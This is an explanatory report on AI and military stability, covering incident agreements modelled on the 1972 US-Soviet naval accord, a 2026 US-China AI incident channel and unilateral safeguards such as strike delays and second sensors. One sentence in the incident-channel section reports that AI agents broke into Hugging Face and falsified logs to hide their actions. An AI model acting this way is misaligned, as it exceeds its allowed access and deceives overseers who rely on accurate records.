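*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends confidence-building measures, steps such as notification and monitoring that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants. One precedent it cites is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their warships had been following and harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

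American naval officials reported fewer serious incidents afterwards, though the agreement may not be the only reason, because relations between the two governments were also improving in the early 1970s. The agreement covered the high seas but could not settle disputes about where they began. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

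Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model, as a forum where governments would share information about the military machine-learning systems they deploy. He suggests that the United States and China could build it on their existing talks about maritime incidents. As of December 2026, it is still a proposal.

The 1972 agreement regulated behaviour that any sailor could see, so neither navy had to inspect the other's ships. An agreement on autonomous systems could avoid the problem of verifying software in the same way. For example, it could require a drone boat to stay 500 metres from a crewed warship, or to broadcast a signal showing that nobody is aboard. Clear rules may matter more for machines than for people. CNAS points out that a human commander can understand an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system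 will follow its program even when the program no longer makes sense.

This approach does not work for software that has no visible behaviour, such as a program at a headquarters that chooses targets. For such software, a government could record what the program recommended and what officers decided, and publish a short code computed from each day's records. After an incident, it could open the records to inspectors, who would recompute the code to check whether anyone had altered the records. But the method cannot show that the original records were complete.

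#### The American and Chinese incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments also established a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

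The channel could help when a government finds a foreign AI agent in one of its networks. Suppose that in a tense period the government would see a 40% chance that such an intrusion was preparation for an attack, and that the other country reports 80% of its accidents before anyone discovers them but also sends false reports to cover 20% of its planned intrusions. A report that arrives before the discovery lowers the 40% to about 14%. A report that arrives afterwards lowers it much less, because a government that had planned the intrusion would send one too.

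The channel also makes unreported intrusions more alarming. In the same example, an unreported intrusion has about a 73% chance of being preparation for an attack. Two governments that set up a channel and then neglect it could therefore end up more suspicious of each other than they were without one.

Reporting incidents early will be difficult. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A company also may not discover an incident in time to report it early. VOA reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

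Even when a communication line works, the other side may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to establish a habit of talking before an emergency.

The channel's status is unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. By early December, neither government had announced that it was working. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination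 on AI's security risks and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The agreement claimed in the title of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is doubtful, because neither of the other two accounts of the meeting mentions such guardrails.

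### What a state can do alone

Some measures work without an agreement, so it matters less that a rival cannot verify them.

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay before any automatic strike | Decision time | Officers found the errors of 1979 and 1980 within minutes | An enemy may destroy weapons during the wait |
| An independent second sensor | Error rate | Satellites and radars contradicted the false data in both years | Cost, and sometimes a slower warning |
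| Labels on intelligence that AI helped produce | Error rate | No military trials | Readers may stop noticing the labels |
| Limits on automatic retaliation | Decision time, and how fast an exchange grows | Mostly theory, plus the 2010 flash crash | A rival may doubt that retaliation will follow |
| Forces that can ride out an attack | First-strike advantage | Strong logic and a mixed record | Expensive, especially for small states |

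Checking warnings against a second sensor has the best evidence behind it, because second sensors have exposed false alarms in the past. A government can measure how many errors its two warning systems share by testing both on the same simulated attacks, decoys and faults, and counting how often they fail together. It should also train the systems on different data, ideally prepared by different teams.

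A delay can slow an automated exchange even if only one side adopts it. In the earlier example, two machines that each replied with 10% more force reached a 17-fold increase within a minute. If one side waits 20 seconds before each reply, at most five replies fit into that minute, and the last is about 1.6 times as strong as the opening move. If that side also replies with 20% less force than it received, the exchange shrinks, even though the rival's machine keeps adding 10%.

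Neither limit would restrain a rival that attacks without waiting for replies. A sensible rule would therefore let machines shoot down incoming missiles at once but make them wait before striking the rival's territory. Perimeter followed a stricter version of this rule.

The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 is the obvious argument for labelling reports that AI helped write. Labels could help a busy staff choose which reports to check, even if they don't make anyone read more carefully. Suppose AI helped write 30 of 100 reports, and that 10% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. A staff with time to check 20 reports will catch about one error if it picks them at random, and about two if it checks only labelled ones. This benefit disappears if reports written with AI are no less accurate than others. A label would be more useful if it listed the original evidence and named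 the person who had checked it.

Careful testing could also make escalation less likely. CNAS warns that governments may cut testing short because they fear others will deploy first. But a rushed weapon may bring no advantage. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven technologies into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

#### Will a greedy rival take advantage?

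The deterrence model predicts that an aggressor will read restraint as weakness, which is a serious objection to some of these measures. For example, a country that promised to wait an hour before firing its air defences would be inviting an attack.

The objection is much weaker against the other measures. Adding a second sensor doesn't weaken a country's defences, and delaying nuclear retaliation doesn't weaken deterrence if the weapons, and someone who can order their use, will survive the delay. Submarines and dispersed missiles are therefore a good investment against either kind of opponent, as long as they are not also well suited to a first strike.

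One side's restraint can also prompt restraint from the other. In September 1991, without waiting for a treaty, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and the two governments removed thousands of weapons from service without inspections. American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep all its promises. But the United States had chosen cuts it could safely make even if the Soviet Union did nothing, so cheating could not do it much harm.

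A state with a few exposed missiles has fewer options. It may be unable to afford submarines or a second network of sensors, and it could lose its whole arsenal during a long delay. A richer rival could help by sharing warning data, much as Schelling suggested in 1958. This has happened once, on a small scale, at the end of 1999, when Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air base in Colorado and watched for missile launches in case the change of date caused computer errors. The following year the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but they never did.
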